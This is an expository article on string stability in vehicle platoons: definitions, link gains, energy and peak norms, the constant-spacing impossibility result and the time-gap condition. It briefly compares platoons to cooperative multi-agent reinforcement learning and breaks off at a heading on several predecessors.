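# String stability in vehicle platoons and hidden error growth among cooperating learned agents

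## Platoons, disturbances and teams of learned agents

When the first car in a line under automatic speed control brakes lightly, the last car can end up braking hard. *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Shladover, Nowakowski and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from California PATH, a transport research programme at Berkeley, in which a deceleration of 0.1 g in the first car (about 3.5 km/h lost every second) can easily become 0.3 g by the fourth. A line is string stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass from car to car. Control engineers distinguish this from how well each car follows on its own. *Experimentally-Driven Analysis of Stability in Connected Vehicle Platooning* (2025) uses "internal stability" for the vehicles' ability to hold their distance and speed, and "string stability" for how disturbances behave along the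 line.

A line of cars can have internal stability but lack string stability, and the usual summary figures may not show this. If most cars are close to where they should be most of the time, the error in following distance, averaged over all the cars and the whole trip, can be small even while the cars at the back are braking hard. Does the same thing happen in other groups of agents that react to one another, particularly teams of AI agents that learn their behaviour from a shared score?

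### Platoons and cruise control

A platoon is a line of vehicles in which each follower controls its speed based on one or more vehicles ahead. Peters Rivas (2015), in *Stability and String Stability Analysis of Formation Control Architectures for Platooning*, builds one up from two cars. The front car travels at a steady speed, and a control system in the car behind measures the distance between them and adjusts the engine to keep that distance fixed. A third car with the same equipment follows the second, a fourth follows the third, and so on to any length. During steady driving, it's reasonable to expect that what works for two cars will work for fifty. But the description of a single pair isn't enough to determine what happens during transients, the periods just after something changes.

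Every follower needs a target distance. A constant-distance rule uses the same target at every speed, while a constant time gap sets the target in seconds of travel, so the distance grows with speed. A gap of 1.5 seconds is 45 metres at 108 km/h and 22.5 metres at 54 km/h. Most cruise control systems on sale use a time gap, but they need some extra distance at low speeds, where the target would otherwise be uncomfortably small.

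Engineers want platoons mainly because shorter gaps fit more cars into a lane and save fuel by cutting air resistance. Shladover and colleagues cite simulations with time gaps in which a lane carries almost 4,000 vehicles an hour, compared with a standard 2,000, when every car exchanges radio messages with its neighbours. The fuel experiments they review all used constant distances, and as of 2014 nobody had demonstrated a fuel saving with time gaps. They also reserve the word "platoon" for constant-distance groups and call time-gap groups "strings". Stüdli, Seron and Middleton (2017), in *Network Systems and String Stability*, use "platoon" for both, which is more convenient because disturbances can grow with either kind of spacing.

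Adaptive cruise control already does this job in ordinary cars. A radar, camera or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detects the vehicle ahead, and the system controls the throttle and brakes to hold the gap. Because it relies only on the car's own sensors, it can measure the distance to the car directly in front and the difference in speed, but it has to estimate that car's acceleration. It can respond to changes further ahead only once the cars in between react to them. Shladover and colleagues calculate that if each car takes 1.5 seconds to sense a change, process it and act, 4.5 seconds pass before the leader's braking affects the fourth car.

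In cooperative adaptive cruise control, each car also transmits data by radio many times a second, such as its speed, location, acceleration and latest control commands. The cars behind combine these messages with their own sensor readings. With an update every 100 milliseconds, a follower can start to brake before the car ahead has slowed measurably, because the messages include the braking command.

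Cooperative systems differ in which cars' messages they use. PATH fitted Infiniti M56 cars with a controller that used data from the car directly ahead and the first car in the line. A controller by Jeroen Ploeg, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, relied mainly on the car directly ahead, so each additional car adds one communication interval of delay. That is far less than the 1.5 seconds per car in the example without radio, and the shorter delay permits shorter gaps. When PATH tested cooperative and ordinary systems with members of the public, the cooperative system offered gaps of 0.6 to 1.1 seconds and the ordinary one offered gaps of 1.1 to 2.2 seconds.

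### Feedback, disturbances and gain

Both kinds of cruise control rest on feedback control. The system measures some quantity, compares it with a target, acts to reduce the difference, and then measures again. In a platoon the difference is the spacing error: the actual gap to the vehicle ahead minus the desired gap. If the desired gap is 30 metres and the actual one is 27, the spacing error is −3 metres and the follower should slow down. A simple controller computes the car's acceleration $a$ from two terms,

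$$a = k_p\,e + k_v\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v),$$

where $e$ is the spacing error, $v$ is the car's own speed and $v_{\text{ahead}}$ is the speed of the car in front. The designer chooses the constants $k_p$ and $k_v$, which set how strongly the car reacts to each. The speed term is there for a reason. With the distance term alone, a car would still be closing in at the moment the gap reached its target, and it would swing back and forth around the right distance instead of settling.

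A disturbance is a departure from steady operation that enters the chain at one point. The standard example is a brief slowdown by the leader, but a gust of wind or a short climb that slows a car in the middle also counts. Wu, Zhang and Dimarogonas (2022), in *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges*, include both outside forces on individual vehicles and acceleration by the leader, since both produce spacing errors. They trace the spread of disturbances to the way engineers have to build long platoons. Radio range is limited and transmission is delayed, so one central computer can't practically control the whole line, and each car has to act on what it can pick up nearby.

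How much of a disturbance passes through a car depends on how fast the disturbance varies. If a leader's speed swings 1 km/h above and below 100 km/h once a minute, the follower has time to keep up, and its speed also swings by about 1 km/h. If the leader's speed swings twice a second, the follower has barely started to speed up when the leader slows down again, so the follower's speed changes less. The gain at a given frequency is the size of the outgoing swing divided by the size of the incoming one. The gain between one follower and the car ahead of it is called the link gain.

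One controller that Stüdli and colleagues simulate amounts to the formula above with $k_p = 5$ and $k_v = 6$ (in units of seconds and metres) and a constant desired distance. Its gain is 1.00 for the one-minute swing and 0.44 for the half-second swing. Between the two, the gain first rises, reaching 1.09 for a swing of about four and a half seconds, so the follower's speed varies more than the speed of the car ahead.

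A transfer function combines all these gains. For each frequency, it gives the factor by which a system multiplies the size of a swing and how far the outgoing swing lags behind the incoming one. If the system is linear, meaning that twice the input produces twice the output, an engineer can use the transfer function to predict the response to any disturbance by breaking the disturbance down into regular swings of many frequencies, working out the response to each, and adding up the results. Real cars are not linear. Stüdli and colleagues regard the linear approximation as good enough for many purposes near the operating conditions for which it was derived, but inaccurate well away from them. It may therefore be inaccurate for hard braking.

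Platoon researchers usually look for the transfer function from one car to the next. Some relate the motions of successive cars, and others relate their spacing errors, as in the early analyses that *String stability of interconnected systems* (Darbha, 1997) reviews. The two functions are the same for identical cars that respond only to the car directly ahead.

The problem of string stability goes back to the 1960s. In *On the optimal error regulation of a string of moving vehicles*, Levine and Athans (1966) designed a feedback system for a dense line of fast vehicles that required data from every vehicle in the line. Later designs used only measurements of nearby vehicles, which caused undesirable behaviour. According to Peters Rivas, Peppard informally defined string stability in 1974 as the property of damping disturbances as they travel down the line. By the 1990s the idea was central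 to research on automated highways, which aimed to carry more traffic safely on the same roads. Darbha treats string stability as the main measure of a platoon's performance.

### Teams of learned agents

In the controllers described so far, an engineer writes down the formula that turns measurements into acceleration. Reinforcement learning arrives at such a rule by trial and error. An agent, meaning a program that acts in some environment, receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is a number that scores the immediate outcome. For a car, the reward might be minus the square of the spacing error, with a further deduction for harsh braking. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the total reward over time. In the notation of *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration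 for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the return is

$$R_{tot} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t,$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it counts for almost nothing.

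In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and an objective. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the cooperative case by its single joint reward. The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which no agent observes the environment's state directly. At each step, each agent receives a local observation and selects an action using only its own observations and past actions. It usually helps to keep the whole history, since the latest observation alone may leave out something important. The actions of all the agents together determine how the state changes and what reward the team gets.

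This cycle links the agents to one another, because one agent's action changes the state that another observes and so affects the second agent's input. In a platoon, for example, when the third car brakes, the radar on the fourth registers a shrinking gap. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that during training each agent influences the others' learning as well as the environment, because what works for one depends on what the rest are currently doing.

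In the most common way of training cooperating agents, called centralised training for decentralised execution, the learning algorithm may use data from every agent, but each finished policy runs on local information alone. The finished policies resemble vehicle platoons and similar networks, which Stüdli and colleagues describe as many agents with a common task, each acting on local information and sometimes on what other agents transmit. The likeness is in who reacts to whom, and the mathematics of platoons doesn't automatically apply to learned agents. A simple platoon controller has a transfer function that an engineer can write down and inspect, whereas a learned policy is often a neural network, which is nonlinear and has no such function.

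Researchers also usually can't compute the best possible set of policies to compare a trained team against. Amato describes the worst-case complexity of finding it as essentially doubly exponential, and most real problems are too large to solve exactly. Researchers therefore train approximate policies and compare their scores.

The usual score is team return, the cumulative reward of the group, summed or averaged over its members. Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) observe in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* that when all the agents share one reward, there is only one return to track. In their review of 75 papers from 2016 to 2022, they track progress on one popular benchmark, a set of battles in the video game StarCraft, by win rate, which also describes the team as a whole. If a ten-car platoon were scored by its average squared spacing error,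 it would get the same score with every car 1 metre out of place as with nine cars exactly in place and the last one 3.2 metres out.

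## What string stability means and what it does not

A single follower is stable if its error dies out in time. If something knocks the car away from its desired distance while the car ahead drives steadily, the spacing error shrinks towards zero. Besselink and Johansson (2017), in *String stability and a delay-based spacing policy for vehicle platoons*, give a chain that shows why this isn't enough in a long line:

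$$\dot{x}_i = -x_i + 2x_{i-1} + w_i.$$

Here $x_i$ is how far vehicle $i$ is from steady operation, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which that changes, and $w_i$ is an outside disturbance on that vehicle. The leader is vehicle 0 and has no vehicle ahead of it. The term $-x_i$ shrinks each error, so a vehicle with no other input loses 63 percent of its error every second. The term $2x_{i-1}$ adds twice the error of the vehicle ahead to the rate of change.

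Suppose the leader starts one unit out, every follower starts in place, and there is no further disturbance. After three seconds the leader's error is down to 0.05. The tenth follower's error climbs to 128 units at ten seconds, then falls below 0.02 by thirty seconds. The twentieth follower's error peaks at about 93,000. Every error dies out, so the chain is stable in time at any length, but the peaks get higher towards the back. Under a steady disturbance of $w_i = 1$ on every vehicle, the errors settle at 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on from the leader back, reaching 1,023 at the ninth follower.

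Stüdli and colleagues distinguish string instability from "eventual instability", where a chain stops settling once it is long enough. A string-unstable chain still settles, but its response gets larger as vehicles join.

### Four definitions

Engineers use "string stability" for several different conditions, and a chain can meet some and fail others. One common condition applies to each pair of neighbours: the link gain must be at most 1 at every frequency. If $Y_i(j\omega)$ describes the swing of vehicle $i$ at frequency $\omega$, then

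$$\left|\frac{Y_i(j\omega)}{Y_{i-1}(j\omega)}\right| \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega \text{ and every } i.$$

Stüdli and colleagues write this condition with "less than", but for speeds the gain must approach 1 as changes become very slow. If the leader slows permanently from 100 to 90 km/h, every follower must end up at 90 too. *Lateral String Stability for Vehicle Platoons* (2026) uses a stricter condition for steering errors, requiring them to shrink by at least a fixed factor at each vehicle. No such factor exists for speeds, because a permanent change in the leader's speed must reach every follower in full.

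The simple controller from the previous section fails the link condition because its highest gain is 1.094. Link gains multiply, so even this small amplification builds up along the platoon. In a line of identical cars, a swing at the worst frequency is 2.5 times as large after ten followers and about 90 times as large after fifty.

Head-to-tail attenuation requires only that the last vehicle's response be no larger than the first's at every frequency, $|Y_N/Y_0| \le 1$. If each car responds only to the one ahead, the head-to-tail gain is the product of the link gains, so damping links can make up for an amplifying one. With link gains of 1.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, a 1 km/h swing in the leader's speed produces swings of 1.5, 1.2, 0.96 and 0.77 km/h in the followers' speeds. The last car's swing, which is what matters to the traffic behind, is smaller than the leader's, but the first follower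 still has a rougher ride than the leader.

A head-to-tail test can also miss growth because of where the disturbance enters. Stüdli and colleagues simulate a platoon in which each car responds to the cars ahead of and behind it. In longer platoons, disturbing the last car causes a larger peak response in the first car, but disturbing the first car doesn't cause a larger response in the last.

A different approach is to put no condition on individual links and instead limit the errors in chains of every length. In the form that Besselink and Johansson give, a chain is string stable if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that, for every number of followers $N$,

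$$\max_i |x_i(0)| < \delta \;\Rightarrow\; \max_i |x_i(t)| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t \ge 0.$$

The definition requires that for any error tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a single limit $\delta$ on the starting errors that keeps every vehicle within the tolerance, however many vehicles there are. The doubling chain fails because no single $\delta$ works for all lengths. To keep the tenth follower within 1 unit, the leader's starting error has to be below 1/128, and for the twentieth follower it has to be below about 1/93,000. A chain that meets the definition is asymptotically string stable if all its errors also die out for small enough starting errors.

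This definition allows links to amplify as long as the total amplification is bounded. If link $i$ has a gain of $1 + 1/i^2$ (2, 1.25, 1.11 and so on), every link amplifies, but the product of the gains never exceeds 3.7.

So far the trouble has come from starting errors or from a push at one point. On a real road, wind and hills act on all the vehicles. Besselink and Johansson therefore define disturbance string stability, which requires

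$$\max_i |x_i(t)| \le \beta\Big(\max_i |x_i(0)|,\, t\Big) + \sigma\Big(\max_i \|w_i\|_\infty\Big) \quad \text{for every } N,$$

where $\|w_i\|_\infty$ is the largest value that the disturbance on vehicle $i$ has reached. The function $\beta$ limits the effect of the starting errors and fades to zero with time. The function $\sigma$ limits the effect of the disturbances and is zero if there are none. Neither may depend on $N$. The inequality only has to hold for starting errors and disturbances below some fixed size, and since it doesn't involve transfer functions, it also applies to nonlinear vehicles.

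Replacing the 2 in the doubling chain with 1 shows what the new condition adds. The link gain is now at most 1 at every frequency, so an error that starts with the leader never grows as it travels back through the platoon. But if $w_i = 1$ for every vehicle, the errors settle at 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, because each vehicle passes on all the error it receives and adds its own $w_i$. With 0.5 in place of the 2, they settle at 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, always below 2.

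Besselink and Johansson prove a general version of this. If each vehicle is stable by itself and its gain from the vehicle ahead stays below a fixed number smaller than 1, the chain is disturbance string stable. A standard theorem guarantees bounded errors in any chain of individually stable systems, but the bound may grow without limit as the chain gets longer. They also show that the gain has to be below 1 only for the quantities that reach the next vehicle. A vehicle's other internal variables may react more strongly.

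Deviations can accumulate in the same way even when each link has its own guarantee. In *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026) prove that each follower stays within the speed range of the car ahead, plus or minus a fixed margin. Applied link by link, that guarantee alone would let the tenth follower's speed fall outside the lead car's range by up to ten times that margin, so they need a separate argument to bound the total.

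The table below applies the four conditions to five chains, treating each link as passing on a fixed multiple of a slow disturbance.

| Link gains | Every link gain at most 1 | Head-to-tail gain at most 1 | Same bound at every length, leader disturbed | Same bound at every length, all vehicles disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 at every link | no | no | no | no |
| $1 + 1/i^2$ at link $i$ | no | no | yes | no |
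| 1.5 once, then 0.8 | no | yes, from the third follower on | yes | yes |
| 1 at every link | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.5 at every link | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The third and fourth rows show that neither the link condition nor disturbance string stability implies the other. For this kind of reason, *Robust Lateral String Stability and Error Attenuation for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons* (2026) defines string stability as a bound that holds at every platoon length with all vehicles disturbed, and examines separately whether errors shrink from one vehicle to the next.

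### Energy and peak

All of these definitions need a way to express the size of a whole signal as one number. The two usual choices are the energy norm and the peak norm,

$$\|x\|_2 = \sqrt{\int x(t)^2\,dt}, \qquad \|x\|_\infty = \max_t |x(t)|.$$

"Energy" here is only a name for the integral of the squared signal and has nothing to do with fuel.

The energy and the peak of the spacing error can move in opposite directions along a chain. Suppose one car's spacing error is 1 metre for 8 seconds, the next car's is 2 metres for 1 second, and the third car's is 4 metres for an eighth of a second. The energies are 8, 4 and 2, while the peaks are 1, 2 and 4. Stüdli and colleagues reproduce a chain that behaves this way, in which each vehicle has half the time constant of the one ahead and so reacts twice as fast. The peak rises with every added vehicle, but the response dies away so much faster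 each time that the chain is string stable by energy and unstable by peak.

The energy norm is popular because it is easy to analyse. For a linear system, the largest ratio between the energy norms of output and input is the highest gain at any frequency, which an engineer can read off the transfer function. A link gain of at most 1 therefore limits only energy, and peaks can still grow. Even a brief large spacing error can cause a collision, so the peak seems the better measure for safety.

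Whether a chain counts as string stable can also depend on whether one measures the error of the worst vehicle or the sum of the squared errors of all vehicles. *About strong string stability of a vehicle chain with time-headway control* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) shows this for a standard controller with a time gap, using the energy norm over time. A large enough time gap makes the chain string stable if the disturbance on each vehicle is limited and the error is that of the worst vehicle, but no time gap is enough if the total disturbance is limited and the total error is measured. This is because each follower damps slow disturbances of the leader only slightly, so no single error is large, but the sum keeps growing as the chain gets longer.

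When Farnam and Sarlette simulated 150 vehicles with a time gap of 5 seconds and random disturbances on every vehicle, the total error levelled off as though the chain met the condition on totals. This happened because the leader's share of the total disturbance got smaller as the chain got longer. When they disturbed only the leader, and slowly, the total error grew as their theorem predicted. A simulation with random noise on every vehicle can therefore miss the error growth that a slow disturbance to the leader causes.

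### Random disturbances

Radio noise never stops, so a follower that relies on noisy messages never settles at exactly the right distance. Over unlimited time its error has infinite energy, so a definition of string stability based on energy can't be applied. In *On stochastic string stability with applications to platooning over additive noise channels*, Vargas, Gordon and colleagues (2024) instead require the mean and variance of each vehicle's error to stay within limits that depend on the disturbances and starting conditions but not on the number of vehicles. A stronger version, "mean square string stability", also requires both to approach fixed values, first as time passes and then further back in the chain.

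The test simulates a leader and 20 followers, each of which receives the position of the car ahead with random noise added, and averages the results over a million runs. With both time gaps tested, every car's mean error goes to zero and its variance settles, so each follower is stable over time. The variance rises from car to car with either gap, but it levels off along the line with the longer gap and keeps rising with the shorter one.

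A link gain of at most 1 is enough to keep the mean bounded. The variance stays bounded only if the gain is strictly below 1 at every frequency above zero, because the noise that enters at each vehicle accumulates at any frequency where the gain is exactly 1. Even in a string-stable platoon, the last car has the largest long-run variance.

### Coherence

A platoon can keep every gap between neighbouring vehicles close to its target and still change noticeably in total length. If each of 100 gaps is 10 centimetres too long, which no driver would notice, the platoon is 10 metres too long. *Coherence in Large-Scale Networks* (Bamieh, Jovanović and colleagues, 2011) studies this effect. It defines coherence as how closely a formation resembles a solid object when random disturbances act on all its vehicles, and measures it by the variance of errors over long distances, such as the error in the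 distance between the two vehicles furthest apart.

In one simulation of 100 vehicles, neighbouring cars keep their distances fairly well while the whole formation slowly stretches and contracts. When only the first vehicle is disturbed, quick disturbances fade within a few cars and slow ones travel further back before fading. The study concludes that the formation is string stable but not coherent. Controllers that use measurements of only nearby vehicles can correct local errors quickly, but a slow wave spanning dozens of cars changes each gap so little that no car has much to correct.

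Bamieh and colleagues call this "not a safety issue", though it could reduce how much traffic a road carries. Their results support the safety claim better for some controllers than for others. If each car also measures its own speed relative to the road, the long-distance variance grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, but the variance of the gaps between neighbours stays bounded. If cars measure only their distance and speed relative to their neighbours, as in the 100-vehicle simulation, the long-distance variance grows with the cube of the number of vehicles, and the variance of the gaps between neighbours grows in proportion to that number. Such formations would not meet Vargas and colleagues' definition of string stability, though they do meet it when only the leader is disturbed.

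### Collisions

String stability limits how much spacing errors grow along a chain of cars. It doesn't guarantee that the cars avoid each other, because the limit can be larger than the gap between them. For example, a chain whose spacing errors never exceed 40 metres, however long it gets, is string stable, but a car following at 30 metres could still hit the one ahead.

The analysis also usually assumes that a car can brake as hard as its controller commands. Trakas and colleagues point out that a platoon may damp small changes in speed and still be unsafe in hard braking, because every vehicle's brakes have a limit. Suppose two cars drive at 108 km/h, 30 metres apart. The front car can brake at 8 m/s² and needs 56 metres to stop, while the rear one can brake at only 5 m/s² and needs 90. They collide even if both start to brake at the same instant, and this could not be predicted from any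 link gain measured in gentle driving. Trakas and colleagues therefore increase the desired gap by a safety margin based on braking distance, and they prove separately from string stability that the cars don't collide.

A platoon can also be string unstable and never crash if it is short or keeps large gaps. Vargas and colleagues claim only that string stability makes it easier to avoid collisions.

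### Is the worst case too much to require?

Most of these definitions have to hold for the worst disturbance within the stated limits. Farnam and Sarlette suggest in *Towards a comprehensive impossibility result for string stability* (2018) that this requirement may make the definitions too strong to be useful. They prove that identical digital controllers that measure only relative positions and speeds can't meet any of the usual definitions, even with nonlinear rules and perfect communication between nearby cars. Their proof uses a steady push that increases in equal steps from the front of the line to the back. In a long chain, independent random disturbances would almost never form this pattern. Farnam and Sarlette compare this to error-correcting codes, which work at large sizes because the errors they can't correct become very unlikely.

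They propose two solutions. Engineers could assume a probability distribution over disturbances, as Vargas and colleagues do, or they could fix the number of vehicles and the acceptable error and look for the best controller for those limits. Wu and colleagues take something close to the second approach for string-unstable platoons. They derive an explicit bound on the largest spacing error, in which the effect of disturbances scales with $\sqrt{n/r}$, where $n$ is the number of followers and $r$ is the number of cars ahead from which each car receives data. For a platoon of a given length, receiving data from four cars instead of one roughly halves that effect. If nobody plans to run more than ten trucks together, a bound for ten trucks may be enough.

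There are still good reasons to use the stricter definitions. Disturbances on a road are often not independent. Besselink and Johansson consider trucks on hilly roads, where the same slope slows one truck after another, and a road that gradually gets steeper could produce something like the stepped push for a while. A probability model that treats each vehicle's disturbance as independent would give such a pattern almost no probability. A bound that holds for every platoon length also lets vehicles join or leave without a new analysis. Farnam and Sarlette compare several versions and regard the one that limits the peak disturbance on each vehicle and the peak error of each gap as the closest to practical concerns. It had received little attention because most researchers worked with frequencies and energy.

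## Why errors grow from one vehicle to the next

A car is keeping a constant 20 metres behind another when the car ahead slows from 30 to 25 m/s. The follower reacts slightly late, so it is briefly the faster car and the gap shrinks by, say, 2 metres. To get those 2 metres back, it has to drive below 25 m/s for a while. The third car then faces a slowdown of more than 5 m/s, and the fourth usually faces a larger one still. The slowdown grows this way with almost any controller that reacts late and returns the follower to its original distance.

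*Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* (Seiler, Pant and Hedrick, 2004) proves that if identical cars use only the gap to the car ahead and try to keep it constant, every linear controller amplifies some disturbances.

### One multiplier per car

Their model of a car has two parts. The vehicle, $H(s)$, turns a commanded acceleration into a position, and the controller, $K(s)$, turns the spacing error into a command. Multiplying by $s$ takes a rate of change, and dividing by $s$ adds up over time. Since acceleration adds up to speed and speed to position, $H$ contains a factor $1/s^2$. Substituting $s = j\omega$ gives the response to a regular swing of frequency $\omega$ (in radians per second).

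Let $X_i$ be the departure of car $i$ from steady driving and $E_i$ its spacing error, and suppose that only the leader is disturbed. Each follower's position is then $X_i = HK\,E_i$, and its spacing error is $E_i = X_{i-1} - X_i$. From the second follower on, the car ahead obeys the same rule, so

$$E_i = HK\,E_{i-1} - HK\,E_i \quad\Rightarrow\quad E_i = \frac{HK}{1+HK}\,E_{i-1} = T\,E_{i-1}.$$

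From the second follower on, each car's spacing error is the error of the car ahead multiplied by $T$, and the size of $T$ at a given frequency is the link gain. The first follower's error is $E_1 = S X_0$, with $S = 1/(1+HK)$, because the leader has no spacing error to pass on. Since $S + T = 1$, a designer can't make both small at the same frequency. A controller that holds the first follower tightly to the leader has a small $S$ and therefore a $T$ close to 1, so nearly all of the remaining error passes to the cars behind.

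For very slow changes, $T = HK/(1+HK)$ always approaches 1, because the factor $1/s^2$ makes $HK$ very large as $s$ approaches zero. For example, suppose the whole line accelerates at a steady 2 m/s² and the controller commands 1 m/s² for each metre of error. The first follower must be 2 metres too far back to keep accelerating at that rate. The second follower needs the same acceleration and has the same controller, so it must also be 2 metres too far back.

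A gain of exactly 1 for slow changes would be harmless to a disturbance from the leader if the gain were lower everywhere else. Seiler and colleagues rule this out with a constraint that they take from earlier work by Middleton and Goodwin. For any controller that makes each follower stable,

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|T(j\omega)|\,\frac{d\omega}{\omega^2} \ge 0.$$

The logarithm is positive at frequencies where errors grow and negative where they shrink. Weighting by $d\omega/\omega^2$ is equivalent to plotting the logarithm against the period of the swing instead of its frequency. On that plot, the area above zero is at least as large as the area below. There is always some area below, because no car can follow a swing of many cycles per second, so $|T|$ falls towards zero at high frequencies. There must therefore be some area above zero too, so $|T|$ exceeds 1 over some range of frequencies.

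The constraint comes from the two steps between acceleration and position, which make $S$ shrink at least as fast as $s^2$ near zero. As a result, $T = 1 - S$ equals 1 and has zero slope at $s = 0$. By a standard result on complex functions, the integral equals $\pi/2$ times that slope, plus terms that are never negative, so the integral cannot be negative.

### A worked example

Seiler and colleagues illustrate the theorem with

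$$H(s) = \frac{1}{s^2(0.1s+1)}, \qquad K(s) = \frac{2s+1}{0.05s+1}.$$

The engine and brakes take about a tenth of a second to deliver the commanded acceleration, and the controller responds to the spacing error plus twice its rate of change, slightly smoothed. With this controller, a single follower's errors die out without oscillating, and the slowest part of the response shrinks by 63 percent in about 1.3 seconds.

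The link gain nevertheless peaks at 1.21, at 0.93 radians per second, a period of about 6.8 seconds. At that frequency the spacing error is about 2.6 times larger after 5 links, 6.7 times after 10 and 45 times after 20. An error of 10 centimetres near the front becomes 4.5 metres twenty links later, almost as large as the example's desired gap of 5 metres. The commanded accelerations grow by the same factor, so a gentle 0.2 m/s² becomes 9 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake. Seiler and colleagues expect that in a longer line either the brakes and engines at the back would reach their limits or cars would collide.

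In a simulation, six cars started from rest, and the leader accelerated to 20 m/s over 12 seconds. The cars furthest from the leader had the largest peak errors.

Most of the amplification would occur even without lag in the engine and brakes. With both lags removed from the example, the peak gain is still 1.15. The controller then has the form of the simple one in the first section, with $k_p = 1$ and $k_v = 2$. For any controller of that form, the condition $|T| \le 1$ reduces to $\omega^2 \ge 2k_p$, so every slower swing grows at least a little, whatever the value of $k_v$.

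Better tuning helps up to a point. Raising $k_v$ from 2 to 6 in the version without lags lowers the peak gain from 1.15 to 1.02. In a platoon of ten trucks, the difference between 1.02 and 1 would barely matter. Over 100 links, though, errors still grow more than ninefold, and the higher $k_v$ makes the car react more strongly to noise in the measured speed difference.

### Information from the leader

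One remedy is to send the leader's position to every car by radio. The command then has two parts,

$$u_i = K_p\,e_i + K_l\,(x_0 - x_i - i\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the desired gap, measured here from the same point on each car, and the second bracket is the car's error relative to the leader. The multiplier becomes $HK_p/(1 + H(K_p + K_l))$, which no longer has to equal 1 for slow changes. During steady acceleration, each car gets part of its command from the leader's data and needs less spacing error to produce the rest.

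Seiler and colleagues split their original controller equally, with $K_p = K_l = K/2$. This halves the multiplier at every frequency, so the peak falls from 1.21 to 0.605. After five links, at most 8 percent of an error remains. They prove that the effect of disturbances on all the cars also stays within a bound that doesn't depend on the platoon's length, whereas without the leader's data it grows without limit as the platoon gets longer.

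If followers used only the leader's broadcast, errors wouldn't propagate at all, but a follower also wouldn't react when a gust slowed the car directly ahead. It would keep going at the leader's speed, and the gap would shrink. The equal split keeps some of the protection that measuring the gap provides.

This approach requires a radio link from the leader to every follower. Wu and colleagues consider this impractical for long platoons, because the broadcast takes time to reach the back. Delay also affects shorter links. According to *Expected String Stability of Human-Led Vehicle Platoons under Stochastic Communication Delays* (2026), delays in real wireless networks are random and occasionally exceed the limit a designer assumed, but designing for the worst possible delay is overly conservative.

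### A gap that grows with speed

A time gap removes the need to make up lost distance. If the car ahead slows by 5 m/s and the time gap is 1 second, the target distance shrinks by 5 metres. The follower can get 5 metres closer while it brakes, so it never has to drive below the new speed to recover that distance.

A common model of adaptive cruise control, which Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) use in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, sets the acceleration to

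$$a = k_1\,(g - g_0 - t_h v) + k_2\,(v_{\text{ahead}} - v),$$

where $g$ is the gap, $g_0$ is the gap at standstill and $t_h$ is the time gap. The gap changes at the rate $v_{\text{ahead}} - v$, so the transfer function from the speed of the car ahead to the follower's own speed is

$$\frac{V_i}{V_{i-1}} = \frac{k_2 s + k_1}{s^2 + (k_2 + k_1 t_h)\,s + k_1}.$$

For the gain to be at most 1, the squared size of the numerator at $s = j\omega$ must not exceed that of the denominator:

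$$k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2 \le (k_1 - \omega^2)^2 + (k_2 + k_1 t_h)^2\omega^2.$$

Expanding both sides, cancelling the common terms and dividing by $\omega^2$ leaves

$$0 \le \omega^2 + k_1\,(k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h - 2).$$

This is hardest to satisfy for very slow swings, where $\omega^2$ is close to zero. It therefore holds at every frequency exactly when

$$k_1 t_h^2 + 2k_2 t_h \ge 2.$$

*A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (Shang and Wang, 2026) calls this the classical condition for time-gap controllers. When $t_h = 0$, the left side is zero, so no choice of $k_1$ and $k_2$ can make a constant-distance controller string stable. A time gap also changes the slope of the transfer function at $s = 0$ to $-t_h$, so the integral in the constraint equals $-\pi t_h/2$ and errors can shrink at every frequency above zero.

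Gunter and colleagues simulated nine followers with $k_1 = k_2 = 0.5$ and a standstill gap of 8 metres. For these values the condition requires a time gap of at least 1.24 seconds. With a time gap of 0.75 seconds, the followers overshot both when the leader slowed down and when it sped up again. With 3.2 seconds they did not overshoot, and each car's response was smoother than that of the car ahead.

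Stability takes up road space. In steady traffic, Shang and Wang's model puts the time between successive cars at $t_h + (g_0 + l)/v$, where $l$ is the length of a car. With 5-metre cars at 108 km/h and Gunter and colleagues' standstill gap, a lane carries about 3,040 cars an hour when $t_h$ is 0.75 seconds, 2,160 when it is 1.24 seconds and 990 when it is 3.2 seconds. At these gains, stability reduces the lane's capacity by at least 29 percent compared with the unstable setting.

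According to the formula, stronger gains would permit a much shorter gap. The controller with $k_p = 5$ and $k_v = 6$ from the first section, which amplifies errors by up to 9 percent at a constant distance, would need a time gap of only 0.16 seconds. But the formula assumes that engines and brakes respond instantly, and real ones lag too much to allow such a short gap. Klinge and Middleton (2009) derived the smallest workable time gap for a general class of linear systems in which each vehicle follows one predecessor. *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles* (Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla, 2018) gives a simple version, in which a car that relies on its own sensors needs a time gap of at least $2\tau_0$ if its engine and brakes may lag by up to $\tau_0$, whatever its gains.

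For trucks they take $\tau_0$ to be about half a second, which means a time gap of 1 second, or about 30 metres at 65 mph. At that distance the trucks behind save no noticeable fuel. Some formations can't use a time gap at all. Aircraft in formation, for example, save fuel only if they hold particular sideways distances, which don't scale with speed.

### Several predecessors

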